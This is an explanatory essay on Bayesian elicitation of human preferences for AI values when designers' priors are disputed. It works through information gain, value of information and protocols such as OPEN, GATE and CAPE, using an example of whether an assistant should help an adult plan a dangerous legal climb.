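# Eliciting Human Preferences for AI Values When the Priors Are Disputed

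## What does it mean to elicit values when the prior is disputed?

Value elicitation means asking people questions, or observing their choices, to learn how they want a system to act on their behalf. Designers of AI assistants depend on it because nobody can write down the right reply to every request in advance. Designers can treat the task as statistical inference. They begin with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for what the respondents might value, and update those probabilities after each answer. The prior influences which questions look worth asking, how many answers the designer needs and sometimes what the designer concludes. When people with a stake in the outcome reject the prior, they have reason to distrust whatever follows from it.

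Suppose an experienced adult climber who knows the risks asks an AI assistant to help him plan a legal ascent without a rope. He is the person most likely to die in the attempt. The assistant can comply, warn him and then comply, or refuse.

Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude says that when a person wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. This suggests warning the person and then helping, although the constitution also lists needless warnings among an assistant's faults and asks for more care where the user may be vulnerable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leans further towards caution. In one example, a user asks how to handle a chainsaw for the first time, and the approved reply refers him to professional guidance and gives no instructions. But in another, a user with a loose grip on a kitchen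 knife asks whether he is chopping correctly, and OpenAI counts a bare referral as a failure to help. The *Model Spec* also tells the assistant to weigh how much knowledge the user needs, which an expert climber could cite in his favour. A designer who had read both documents could defend more than one reply to the climber, and might reasonably want to ask people what they think.

### Preferences, values and utility

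A *preference* is an ordering of two options, such as help with a warning over refusal. A *value* is a concept people use to judge options and give reasons, such as honesty, health or autonomy. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, a person with such a function picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of consistency. The *target values* of an elicitation protocol are the values or preferences it tries to learn so that an AI system can act on them.

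Much work on AI alignment, the project of making AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values, collects people's preferences as a stand-in for their values. This is practical because a respondent can choose between two replies in seconds, and a utility function can summarise thousands of such choices in a form that a machine can maximise and apply to requests nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had become the leading developers' main method by 2024, works this way. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use those picks to fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that scores replies, and then train the assistant further to produce high-scoring ones. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this method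 assumes that, apart from noise, the picks all reflect a single true reward function.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the fullest critique of the substitution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference records which option someone considers better but not why, and that a designer needs the reasons to predict a judgment about a new case. For example, two respondents may both choose to have the assistant help the climber and include a warning, one out of respect for his autonomy and the other because a warning protects the company from blame. They may well choose differently if the climber asks the assistant to drop the warning.

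Their other main objection is that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, but people sometimes find that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A respondent torn between the climber's autonomy and his life may be in the same position, but a forced choice will still record a preference. Some evidence suggests that such gaps are common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow, though the experiments tested decisions under uncertainty, not opinions about AI.

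Preferences can still be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose instead that the system follow standards that fit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. In the climber's case, a designer would then ask what a good assistant ought to do for him rather than which reply the respondent likes better. Someone would still have to ask people questions and interpret their answers, so the problem of the prior remains.

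### From an answer to a probability

Suppose a designer considers only two hypotheses about a respondent: she puts the climber's autonomy first, or she puts his physical protection first. The prior gives each hypothesis a probability. Its *support* is the set of possible target values with a probability above zero, here just these two. Realistic supports are larger but still bounded. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), for example, an assistant that recommends flights tries to learn how a traveller weighs departure time, duration, stops and price, and each weight can take only five values between −1 and 1.

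The designer also needs a *response model*, an assumed link between what a person values and how she answers. Say that the question is whether warned help or refusal is the better reply, and that a respondent who puts autonomy first chooses warned help 80% of the time, while one who puts protection first does so 30% of the time. People misread questions and have odd moments, so neither figure is 0 or 100. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the response model to give the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis once the answer is in:

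P(values given answer) = P(answer given values) × P(values) / P(answer)

Two designers, Nadia and Tom, share this response model but have different priors. Nadia gives the autonomy hypothesis a probability of 50%, and Tom gives it 20%. The respondent chooses warned help. Nadia's posterior is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 73%. Tom's is 0.8 × 0.2 divided by (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 40%. The answer raised both probabilities, but Nadia and Tom still disagree about which hypothesis is more likely.

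The figures of 80% and 30% need not come from nowhere. The usual source for comparisons of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

This is a logistic function. The chance of choosing A is 50% when the utilities are equal and approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. A respondent who rates warned help 1.39 units above refusal will choose it about 80% of the time, and one who rates it 0.85 units below will choose it about 30% of the time. Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding ten units to every reply's utility changes nothing. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a respondent finds all the replies good or all of them bad.

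*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model deliberately minimal and treats it as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are literally a single number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recounts that statisticians have shown the standard estimation method recovers the true parameters when people's answers follow the model, but most of the problems arise because the answers may not follow it.

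### The elicitation loop

Some protocols choose each question based on earlier answers. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) sets out the version that later work builds on. The program finds the best action under its current probabilities, then estimates the expected loss, which is how much worse that action would be, on average, than the best action given the person's true utilities. If the loss is below a threshold, the program stops and recommends the action. Otherwise it asks the question whose answer it expects to be most useful, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats the process.

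Nadia and Tom can run this loop on the climber's case. To keep the arithmetic short, they choose only between warned help and refusal, and they stop once the expected loss falls below 0.25. If the respondent puts autonomy first, refusal has a loss of 1.39 units; if she puts protection first, warned help has a loss of 0.85. She answers a series of comparable questions and chooses warned help every time.

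| Answers so far | Nadia: probability of autonomy | Nadia: best reply (expected loss) | Tom: probability of autonomy | Tom: best reply (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | warned help (0.42) | 20% | refusal (0.28) |
| 1 | 73% | warned help (0.23), stops | 40% | warned help (0.51) |
| 2 | | | 64% | warned help (0.31) |
| 3 | | | 83% | warned help (0.15), stops |

Tom and Nadia end with the same reply, but Tom needs three answers and Nadia needs one. His expected loss rises after the first answer because it contradicts what he expected and leaves him less sure.

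The loop is older than the field of AI alignment. Chajewska and colleagues built theirs for prenatal diagnosis, where the available tests carried a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often applied one "universal" utility function to every patient, which led to the same advice for all women over 35. The program instead treated each patient's utilities as unknown, with a prior that could come from the recorded utilities of earlier patients. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) added a penalty for each question and a chance that the person answers wrongly, and treated the whole interview as one planning problem in which the person's utilities stay hidden. Boutilier also noted that averaging over different possible utility functions makes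 sense only if their scales are comparable, which is an assumption of the table above. AI researchers later carried the idea into *assistance games*, in which a human and a machine work towards the human's reward function and the machine is uncertain what that function is. Instead of conducting a separate interview, the machine treats whatever the human does or says as evidence, and must decide when it has enough evidence to act.

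### Efficiency and validity

*Efficiency* is how few answers a protocol needs to reach a stated accuracy. *Validity* is whether the result describes what the respondents value rather than what the designer assumed. A protocol can easily be efficient without being valid. Nadia's protocol is quicker than Tom's only because her prior leaned further towards the answer she received. If the respondent had put protection first but chosen warned help by mistake, which the response model allows 30% of the time, Nadia would have stopped at once with the wrong result, and Tom would have kept asking.

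Even a large sample can give invalid results. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) reviews the errors that survey statisticians have identified. The people a designer can reach may differ from the people the system will affect, and those who decline to take part often differ from those who agree. Some respondents say yes to most things or favour whichever option comes first. A question may also measure its concept badly, as when "safety" means the climber's life to one respondent and the company's reputation to another. Of the errors on their list, only random sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that designers should, where they can, align systems with explicit axioms and rely less on observed behaviour. This remedy is less convincing than the statistical argument, because somebody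 must still choose the axioms.

### Factual, modelling and normative disputes

People who say they reject a prior may be objecting to different things, and how much collecting more answers can help depends on what they object to.

Nadia and Tom have a *factual dispute*, meaning they disagree about what respondents value. Both gave each hypothesis some probability and accept the same response model, so enough answers from people they both consider the right sample will bring their posteriors together and settle the dispute.

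In a *modelling dispute* the parties disagree about which values the protocol can represent, or about how answers relate to them. Suppose 55% of a large sample prefer warned help to refusal. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled answers gives a utility difference of 0.2, which is close to indifference. But if half the sample puts autonomy first and half puts protection first, with the response rates given earlier, the pooled figure is also 55%, even though no respondent is close to indifferent. More paired comparisons will estimate the 55% more precisely but will not show whether people are nearly indifferent or divided into two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between two options cannot identify such a mixture of types, and that a designer needs rankings of three or more. Asking each person to rank all three replies to the climber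 may therefore help distinguish the two cases, even though another ten thousand paired comparisons would not.

Respondents' answers settle modelling disputes only in part. They can expose a bad model, for instance when a respondent consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single utility scale can produce, but several models may fit the same answers equally well. Respondents who pick help that comes with a warning may want the warning, or they may pick it because they are used to warnings or notice the warning first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that passively collected comparisons cannot separate what people want from what they attend to and what they take as the default, and that neither a prior nor more data fixes this. The argument is limited to passive collection, so a designer who deliberately varies the order and the default can presumably learn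 more. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences. An assumption about human rationality therefore has to come from somewhere other than the choices themselves.

A *normative dispute* concerns which values, or whose, should count and how much. Suppose every adult in the country has answered, and Nadia and Tom accept the response model and agree that 70% favour warned help and 30% favour refusal. Nadia may still hold that the climber's own wish should decide, because the risk is his. Tom may want to give special weight to the volunteers who would have to recover him from the cliff. Conitzer and colleagues list whom to ask, and how to combine their judgments, among the questions that engineers have to answer one way or another when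 a system learns from human feedback. A survey could ask people who ought to have a say, and near-unanimous replies would make Tom's position or Nadia's harder to maintain. But the designer would first have to decide whom to survey and how much each reply should count, which is what Nadia and Tom disagree about.

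## How does a protocol choose its questions, and how does the prior steer that choice?

In the climber's case, Nadia and Tom asked a run of comparable questions, so they never had to choose between them. A protocol with several different questions available needs a measure of how useful each would be that it can calculate before anyone answers. To calculate it, the protocol must predict the answers, and its predictions depend partly on the prior. Two designers who agree about everything except the prior may therefore begin with different questions.

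### Expected information gain

The usual measure is *expected information gain*, the average amount by which a question reduces the designer's uncertainty about the target values. Uncertainty here means *entropy*:

H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

The sum runs over the possible target values v. Entropy is zero when the designer is certain of one hypothesis and highest when all of them are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is the same as one bit. For a question q with possible answers y,

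EIG(q) = H(values) − Σ P(y given q) × H(values given y)

The first term is the designer's current uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty she expects to have left, averaged over the answers she might hear.

Nadia and Tom have already used one such question, whether warned help or refusal is the better reply. Nadia gives autonomy 50%, so her entropy before the answer is 0.693 nats. She expects to hear "warned help" 55% of the time, which would raise her probability for autonomy to 73% and leave 0.586 nats. She expects "refusal" 45% of the time, which would lower it to 22% and leave 0.530 nats. Her expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.561 nats, for an expected information gain of 0.133 nats. For Tom, who gives autonomy 20%, the expected gain is only 0.084 nats. Hearing "warned help" would raise his entropy from 0.500 to 0.673 nats, just as it raised his expected loss earlier,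 but the average over both possible answers is never higher than his starting entropy.

Expected information gain also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy that would remain if the designer already knew the respondent's values. A good question is therefore one whose answer she cannot predict now but could predict if she knew what the respondent valued. If a question is so vague that everybody answers at random, she cannot predict the answers, but she learns nothing from them either. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, saw a version of this in simulated ability tests. Weak candidates guessed more, which made their answers harder to predict, but the program did not converge on their true ability any faster.

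Respondents may also skip a question, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights the information gain by the chance that people respond. This adds a second prior, over people's willingness to answer, which someone could also dispute.

### Value of information

The statistician Dennis Lindley set out this approach in 1956. As *Active Inference with People* (2026) recounts, he thought information gain suitable for experimenters who want to learn how things stand and have no particular choice to make. A designer of an AI assistant usually does have decisions to make. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, gives the general recipe: choose a utility function that reflects the purpose of the experiment, average it over the possible answers and the possible truths, and run the experiment with the highest average. Expected information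 gain is one choice of utility function. The main alternative is the *value of information*, which measures how much a question improves the final decision:

VOI(q) = Σ P(y given q) × (expected utility of the best reply after y) − (expected utility of the best reply now)

With the losses used earlier for the climber's case (1.39 units for wrongly refusing, 0.85 for wrongly helping), warned help has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of autonomy exceeds 38%. Nadia, at 50%, would offer warned help. If she heard "refusal", her probability would fall to 22% and she would switch, reducing her expected loss by 0.35 units. She expects that answer 45% of the time, so the question is worth 0.16 units to her. Tom, at 20%, would refuse. An answer of "warned help" would raise his probability to 40%, and he would switch but gain almost nothing, so the question is worth 0.02 units to him.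 Measured in nats, the question was worth nearly two-thirds as much to Tom as to Nadia.

A third designer, Priya, gives autonomy 90%. If she hears "refusal", she will still be at 72% and still offer warned help. The question has an expected information gain of 0.05 nats, but it has no value for her decision because neither answer can change what she does. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, note more generally that often only a small part of the information available to a recommender system bears on what to recommend. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, prove that, for one class of problems, learning about quantities that do not affect the decision adds nothing to their measure of a good experiment. When they tested their method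 on locating a source, managing an epidemic and setting drug doses, many more designs came close to the best one for the decision than an analysis based on information gain would have suggested.

The value of information also supplies a stopping rule. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) suggests ending the interview when the value of the next question falls below a tolerance or below the burden of asking it. For Priya, this means asking no questions. That may be sensible given her prior, but anyone who doubts the prior will notice that the protocol never tested it. Part of the problem is that most programs look only one question ahead, because planning a whole interview takes far more computation. It would take three refusals in a row to change Priya's reply, so the first question alone is worth nothing to her, although three together are worth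 about 0.02 units. A program that looks one question ahead would therefore stop even if the burden of asking were almost zero.

The main practical argument for information gain is that it takes less computation than value of information. Vendrov and colleagues note that the question with the highest value of information is hard to find in a large catalogue, because a million items make about 500 billion pairs and scoring each pair requires working out the best recommendation after every possible answer. They avoid scoring every pair by letting the items' attributes vary continuously, searching for the best hypothetical items, and then replacing those with the nearest real ones.

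The designer of a general assistant cannot list the requests it will receive, so she does not know which decisions the answers to her questions should improve. She would also have to say how bad each mistake is, and people who dispute her prior may dispute that too. She can calculate information gain without the list or these judgments, but the result still depends on which values she decides to be uncertain about. It also treats a nat of information about the climber's taste in prose as equal to a nat about whether he should live with the risk he chooses.

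### OPEN, a protocol built on information gain

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a protocol that combines information gain with a language model, and tests it on recommending news articles. A language model is useful here because the formulas above need a list of things people might care about, and in most real settings no such list exists.

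OPEN first gives GPT-4 a description of the task. GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Each feature then receives a weight, positive if the user likes it and negative if she dislikes it. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, which makes liking and disliking equally likely. OPEN uses the ranking to set the curve's width, multiplying the spread by 1.2 − 0.12i, where i is the feature's rank. With ranks counted from 0 to 9, the multiplier falls from 1.2 for the top feature to 0.12 for the last. Counting from 1 would give the last feature a multiplier of zero, so no answer could change its weight.

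This has a large effect on which questions the program asks. If two articles differ in a single feature, and a user's weight for that feature is equally likely to be +1.2 or −1.2, her choice between them has an expected information gain of about 0.15 nats under the Bradley–Terry model. If the weight is equally likely to be +0.12 or −0.12, the gain is about 0.002 nats. The program will therefore ask about the features at the top of GPT-4's list long before those at the bottom. A user who cares a great deal about the bottom feature may run out of time before the program asks about it.

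The program chooses each question from pairs of hypothetical articles, where each article has two features. Ten features give 45 such articles and 990 pairs. The program estimates the expected information gain of the pairs and picks the pair with the highest estimate. GPT-4 then turns that pair into an ordinary question, such as whether the user would prefer an article on science and politics or one on food and celebrities, and writes an example for each option.

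After the user answers, the program updates its beliefs. It cannot calculate the exact posterior for ten continuous weights, so it uses a *particle filter*. It holds many imaginary users, which Handa and colleagues call personas, each with its own set of ten weights. It reweights every persona by the probability that such a person would have given the user's answer. A persona for whom the chosen article is better by one unit counts about 2.7 times as much as one for whom it is worse by one unit. The program then fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas, draws a new set from it and chooses the next question. Because a bell curve has a single peak, the program will settle on something in between if the answers point to two quite different kinds of person.

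For the user study, Handa and colleagues recruited 39 to 48 people for each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs taken from the *New York Times*. A method's score was the area under the curve of its improvement in accuracy over time, so a method scored higher if it learned quickly.

The score was highest when OPEN both chose the questions and made the predictions. It fell when the researchers kept OPEN's predictor but let GPT-4 choose the paired comparisons by itself, which is the study's most direct evidence that calculating information gain helped. The score also fell when they showed users the chosen comparison as raw features, without GPT-4's wording, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". GPT-4's wording therefore seems to have mattered too.

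When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than paired comparisons, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the pairs. The full OPEN system still did better than open-ended questions with GPT-4 predicting, but its Bayesian predictor can use only paired answers, so no condition combined open-ended questions with a Bayesian predictor. The study therefore doesn't show whether open-ended questions would do better than well-chosen comparisons if a Bayesian predictor handled the answers in each case.

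Comparisons between predictors are harder to interpret because the scoring rule measures improvement from each method's own starting accuracy. OPEN's prior is centred on zero, so its predictions start close to chance, while GPT-4 may start with a reasonable guess about which articles people like and have less room to improve. This does not affect the comparison between OPEN's pairs and GPT-4's pairs, since both used OPEN's predictor. The study also covered only news articles, where people have less at stake than in the climber's case.

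### GATE and free-form questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a protocol that doesn't use this calculation, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instructs it to ask something informative and easy to answer. Depending on the version, GPT-4 invents test cases for the user to judge, asks yes-or-no questions, or asks open-ended ones. At the end, GPT-4 reads the transcript and predicts what the user would say about new cases.

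Li and colleagues ran GATE and several alternatives with 388 participants on three tasks: recommending articles, deciding which email addresses a program should accept, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Each interview again lasted five minutes. GATE predicted people's judgments better than a paragraph they had written about their own preferences in 6 of 10 comparisons by final score, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. The yes-or-no version beat the written paragraphs on every task, but on the bread question, the only moral task and so the most relevant to AI values, the sample was too small to show that the difference was more than chance.

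The email task suggests that questions can help partly because people do not always remember their own exceptions until they see a case. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". In the OPEN study, Handa and colleagues similarly found that participants' own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly.

GATE still depends on prior assumptions, but they are inside GPT-4, and nobody has written them down as probabilities. In the OPEN study, some people who received GPT-4's open-ended questions noticed these assumptions. One said the chatbot had missed much of what they wrote "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept asking the same thing. A critic of OPEN can read its ten features, object that something is missing, such as rescuers, and calculate which questions a different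 ranking would produce. With GATE, the critic can read the transcript but can only guess why the model asked what it did. But GATE lets respondents bring up rescuers themselves, which OPEN's fixed list does not.

Training may combine some advantages of both. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes language models trained to imitate a Bayesian agent whose questions maximise expected information gain. The skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training, so a designer probably could not train such a model on flight bookings and then trust it to ask about dangerous climbs.

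### Two designers, two opening questions

Designers who disagree only about the prior can still choose different questions. An example with two questions shows this. It is adapted from *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022), in which a doctor chooses between two blood tests that err in different ways.

Nadia and Tom are about to interview someone new. The hypothesis is again that she puts the climber's autonomy first, but this time Nadia gives it a 70% probability and Tom 30%. They can ask one of two questions. Question A is whether adults should be free to take up legal but dangerous sports. Everyone who puts autonomy first says yes, but so do half of the people who do not. Question B is whether the climber's wishes should prevail over his safety when the two conflict. It addresses the hypothesis directly but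 is easy to misread, and 18.4% of people in each group give an answer that doesn't match their own view.

| Prior for autonomy | Information from A (nats) | Information from B (nats) | Value of A (units) | Value of B (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Tom) | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 70% (Nadia) | 0.215 | 0.183 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

At 50% the two questions are equally informative. Nadia would ask A first, and Tom would ask B first. In the value columns, which use the same gains and losses as before, the same questions lead by a wider margin.

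A "no" to question A rules the hypothesis out, because nobody who puts autonomy first would give that answer. Nadia expects a "no" only 15% of the time, but it would overturn her belief. Tom already doubts the hypothesis, so he would learn less from a "no". A "yes" would raise his estimate only to 46%, because he would suspect it came from someone in the other group. Question B is better for him, since a "yes" would raise his estimate to 66%. Its errors are symmetrical, so it is equally informative at priors of 30% and 70%. Go and Isaac argue that a cautious doctor who is unsure of a prior near 50% should choose a test with symmetrical errors, because it has the better worst case.

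A designer with a mistaken prior will also misjudge how much she will learn. Suppose Nadia interviews many people and only 30% of them put autonomy first. She will hear "no" to question A from 35% of them, rather than the 15% she expected. The average distance between her beliefs before and after an answer will be 0.45 nats, rather than the 0.21 she expected. She learns more than she planned because her prior needed more correction. In other cases the designer overestimates how much she will learn, and the question that looks best teaches her little.

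Sloman and colleagues point out that a prior of this kind affects both the conclusions a designer draws and the data she collects. They ran simulations to see whether choosing questions adaptively still helps when the prior is wrong. In simulated ability tests, adaptive choice with a wrong prior ended up closer to the truth than a fixed set of questions with the right prior. In a second set of simulations, on how fast people forget, adaptive choice again beat the fixed set when both used the same prior, but a fixed set with the right prior generally did better than adaptive choice with a badly wrong one. In both sets of simulations, a broad prior, which spread its probability widely, nearly caught up with the right prior.

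These results are encouraging for Nadia and Tom, but the simulated people answered exactly as the response model assumed, and the interviews were long, with 31 questions in one case and 100 in the other. A five-minute interview leaves less time to make up for starting with a broad prior.

### How many answers a prior costs

The effect of a disputed prior is easiest to measure in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Each "yes" to question B adds 1.49, the natural logarithm of 81.6/18.4, and each "no" subtracts the same amount. A designer can therefore track the total change by subtracting the number of "no" answers from the number of "yes" answers.

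Priya gives autonomy 90%, which is 2.20 in log-odds. She needs another 0.75 to reach 95%, so a lead of one "yes" over "no" is enough. A critic who gives autonomy 10% starts at −2.20 and needs another 5.14, so he needs a lead of four. If the respondent does put autonomy first, 81.6% of her answers will be "yes", and the lead will grow by 0.632 per answer on average. Priya will then need about 1.6 answers and the critic about 6.3, assuming that errors in the answers are independent and that each continues until convinced that the respondent puts autonomy first.

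The critic may never get that far, because if he also stops once he is 95% sure that the hypothesis is false, a single "no" at the start will end his interview. Under this rule, he has a 22.5% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis when a respondent does put autonomy first, and Priya has the same chance of wrongly accepting it when a respondent does not.

When Priya stops with a lead of one "yes", she is 97.6% sure. The same record has moved the critic from 10% to 33%. That is still below the 38% at which warned help becomes the better reply, so he would keep refusing the climber, whom Priya's assistant would help. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Priya's 95% threshold measures her own confidence, most of which she had before the interview began, so reaching it means little to someone who rejects her prior.

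Priya could continue until the critic is convinced too. This would take 4.7 more answers on average, and by then she would be 99.97% sure. The extra questions would be entirely for his benefit, so whether they are worth asking depends on how much his agreement matters.

Statisticians have studied for decades how to design a study when the designer must account for a prior she does not hold. Lindley and Singpurwalla, in *On the evidence needed to reach agreed action between adversaries*, work out how much testing a manufacturer should do when it hopes to change a sceptical consumer's decision. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*, study how large a sample to collect when someone with the same goals but a different prior will analyse it. Burt, in *Towards agreement*, sets a stricter target, requiring a high enough probability that every member of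 a group with different priors will reach the correct decision.

### Why the critic can reuse the answers

The critic can use Priya's transcript without repeating the interview, starting from his own prior and updating it one answer at a time. Bayes' rule uses the probability of each answer given the question and the respondent's values, which does not depend on Priya's prior. As Sloman and colleagues point out, the probability of an answer given a set of values stays the same at any stage of the experiment. Priya's prior influenced which question she asked, but once she has asked it, a "yes" to question B multiplies anyone's odds by 4.43.

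The critic may still worry that Priya stopped when the record suited her. She stopped as soon as "yes" was ahead by one, so every interview she finishes under that rule ends with the same lead, and a simple count of "yes" answers would be misleading. But her rule would eventually produce that lead for every respondent who puts autonomy first, and for only 22.5% of those who do not. The ratio of these two figures is also 4.43, so the critic reaches 33% whether or not he accounts for her stopping rule.

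For reuse, the critic needs the complete record, including any interviews that Priya abandoned. If she chose a question because of something the respondent had told her in private, her choice is itself evidence, and the critic cannot use it unless she tells him. She and the critic must also accept the response model, which here assumes that an earlier question does not change how people answer a later one.

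The answers may also be less useful to the critic than the ones he would have collected. If Nadia had asked question A, Tom could have used the reply, but its expected information gain for him was about 12% lower than question B's. The problem is harder in OPEN, where the program never asked directly about a feature that GPT-4 left off its list. A critic who thinks that feature is decisive may find little in the transcript to use, whatever his prior.

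Reuse works less well for some modelling disputes. Suppose Nadia and Tom want to know whether people are nearly indifferent about the climber or divided into two camps. To work out how probable the answers are if there are two camps, Tom needs a prior for how large the camps are and how strongly each feels. Sloman and colleagues show that the evidence for one model over another depends on such priors. In their simulations, a wrong prior sometimes favoured the wrong model, and adaptive questioning made this error worse. So Nadia and Tom could read the same transcript, agree on how a person with any given values would answer, and still disagree about which model the answers support.

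## Where do priors over values come from, and whom do they serve badly?

Priya gave the autonomy hypothesis 90% before her interview, and her critic gave it 10%. Anyone affected by the result could ask either of them where the figure came from. A designer might reply that she tried to assume nothing, used data from earlier respondents, asked experts, or asked a language model, and each reply gives different people grounds to object. Most experiments that compare such priors concern consumer choices, the style of an answer or robot tasks rather than contested moral questions, so their results may not carry over to the climber's case.

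### Priors that are meant to be neutral

A designer who wants to be neutral usually spreads probability evenly, but the result depends on how she divides up the hypotheses. Suppose Nadia starts with two hypotheses, autonomy first and protection first, and gives each 50%. A colleague points out that "protection" could mean the climber's safety or the rescuers', and splits it into two hypotheses. An even spread now gives autonomy 33%. If the losses stay the same, that is below the 38% needed for warned help to be the better reply, so Nadia's default changes to refusal even though nobody has learned anything about the respondents.

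A flat prior over a continuous quantity also depends on the scale chosen. Suppose Nadia treats every utility difference between warned help and refusal from −4 to 4 as equally likely, while Tom treats every chance from 0% to 100% that a respondent chooses warned help as equally likely. The Bradley–Terry formula converts one scale into the other, and the two priors disagree. Nadia's gives a 45% probability that a respondent would pick the same reply more than nine times in ten, while Tom's gives 20%. If Nadia widens her range to run from −10 to 10, hoping to be more open-minded, her figure rises to 78%, because the logistic curve squeezes all large utility differences into the two ends of the probability scale. Someone who thinks most people are torn about the climber could fairly object that her flat prior assumes the opposite.

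The Jeffreys prior is a partial remedy because its formula gives equivalent results on every scale. But the formula depends on the response model, so it will not satisfy anyone who disputes that model.

A prior centred on zero, like OPEN's, can also favour some replies over others. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used one as a baseline for predicting people's choices in seven existing datasets. On two of them it did worse than guessing, because it favours options with extreme attributes. It was right 26% of the time on Swiss intercity journeys, where guessing would give 35%, and 22% of the time on trips in London, where guessing would give 25%.

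The same thing would happen to the climber. Suppose the replies lie on a scale of caution, with plain help at −1, warned help at 0 and refusal at 1, and a respondent's weight on caution is equally likely to be 2 or −2. Refusal has the highest utility if the weight is 2, and plain help does if it is −2. Warned help never has the highest utility, and the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options predicts that a respondent will choose it only 12% of the time. This prior treats caution and permissiveness equally, but people who favour a compromise could object that it almost rules them out.

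### Priors fitted to earlier respondents

A designer can instead survey some people first and use the results as the prior for the next person. The standard method is a hierarchical model, which assumes that each person's weights come from a population distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its centre and spread from earlier answers. The centre is the initial estimate of a new respondent's weights. In the comparison by Arcanjo and colleagues, these priors gave the most accurate predictions on all seven datasets before a new user had made any choice. They require earlier respondents from the same population who faced a comparable task.

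*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a program that learns from earlier respondents' complete profiles which preferences about an assistant's writing tend to go together. If a new user dislikes a conversational tone, CAPE infers that she probably wants formal definitions and asks about those next. It also predicts preferences it never asks about. The researchers tested it with simulated users on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems. After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile and scored it on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of what the user wants. CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5.

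Most of CAPE's score came from the prior. When the researchers asked no questions and assumed every user had the population's average preferences, the score averaged 75.5, so asking five questions added only about 5 points. How CAPE chose its questions mattered even less, saving about one question per user compared with choosing them at random.

People with unusual combinations of values have the most reason to object to such a prior. Suppose that most earlier respondents who wanted the assistant to help the climber also wanted it to give frank advice about recreational drugs. CAPE would attribute the second view to a new respondent as soon as she expressed the first, and if it never asked her about drugs, she would have no chance to correct it. Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct inferred preferences, and they warn that population data may contain social biases. Their tests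 provide little evidence about rare preferences because they excluded preferences shared by fewer than three users.

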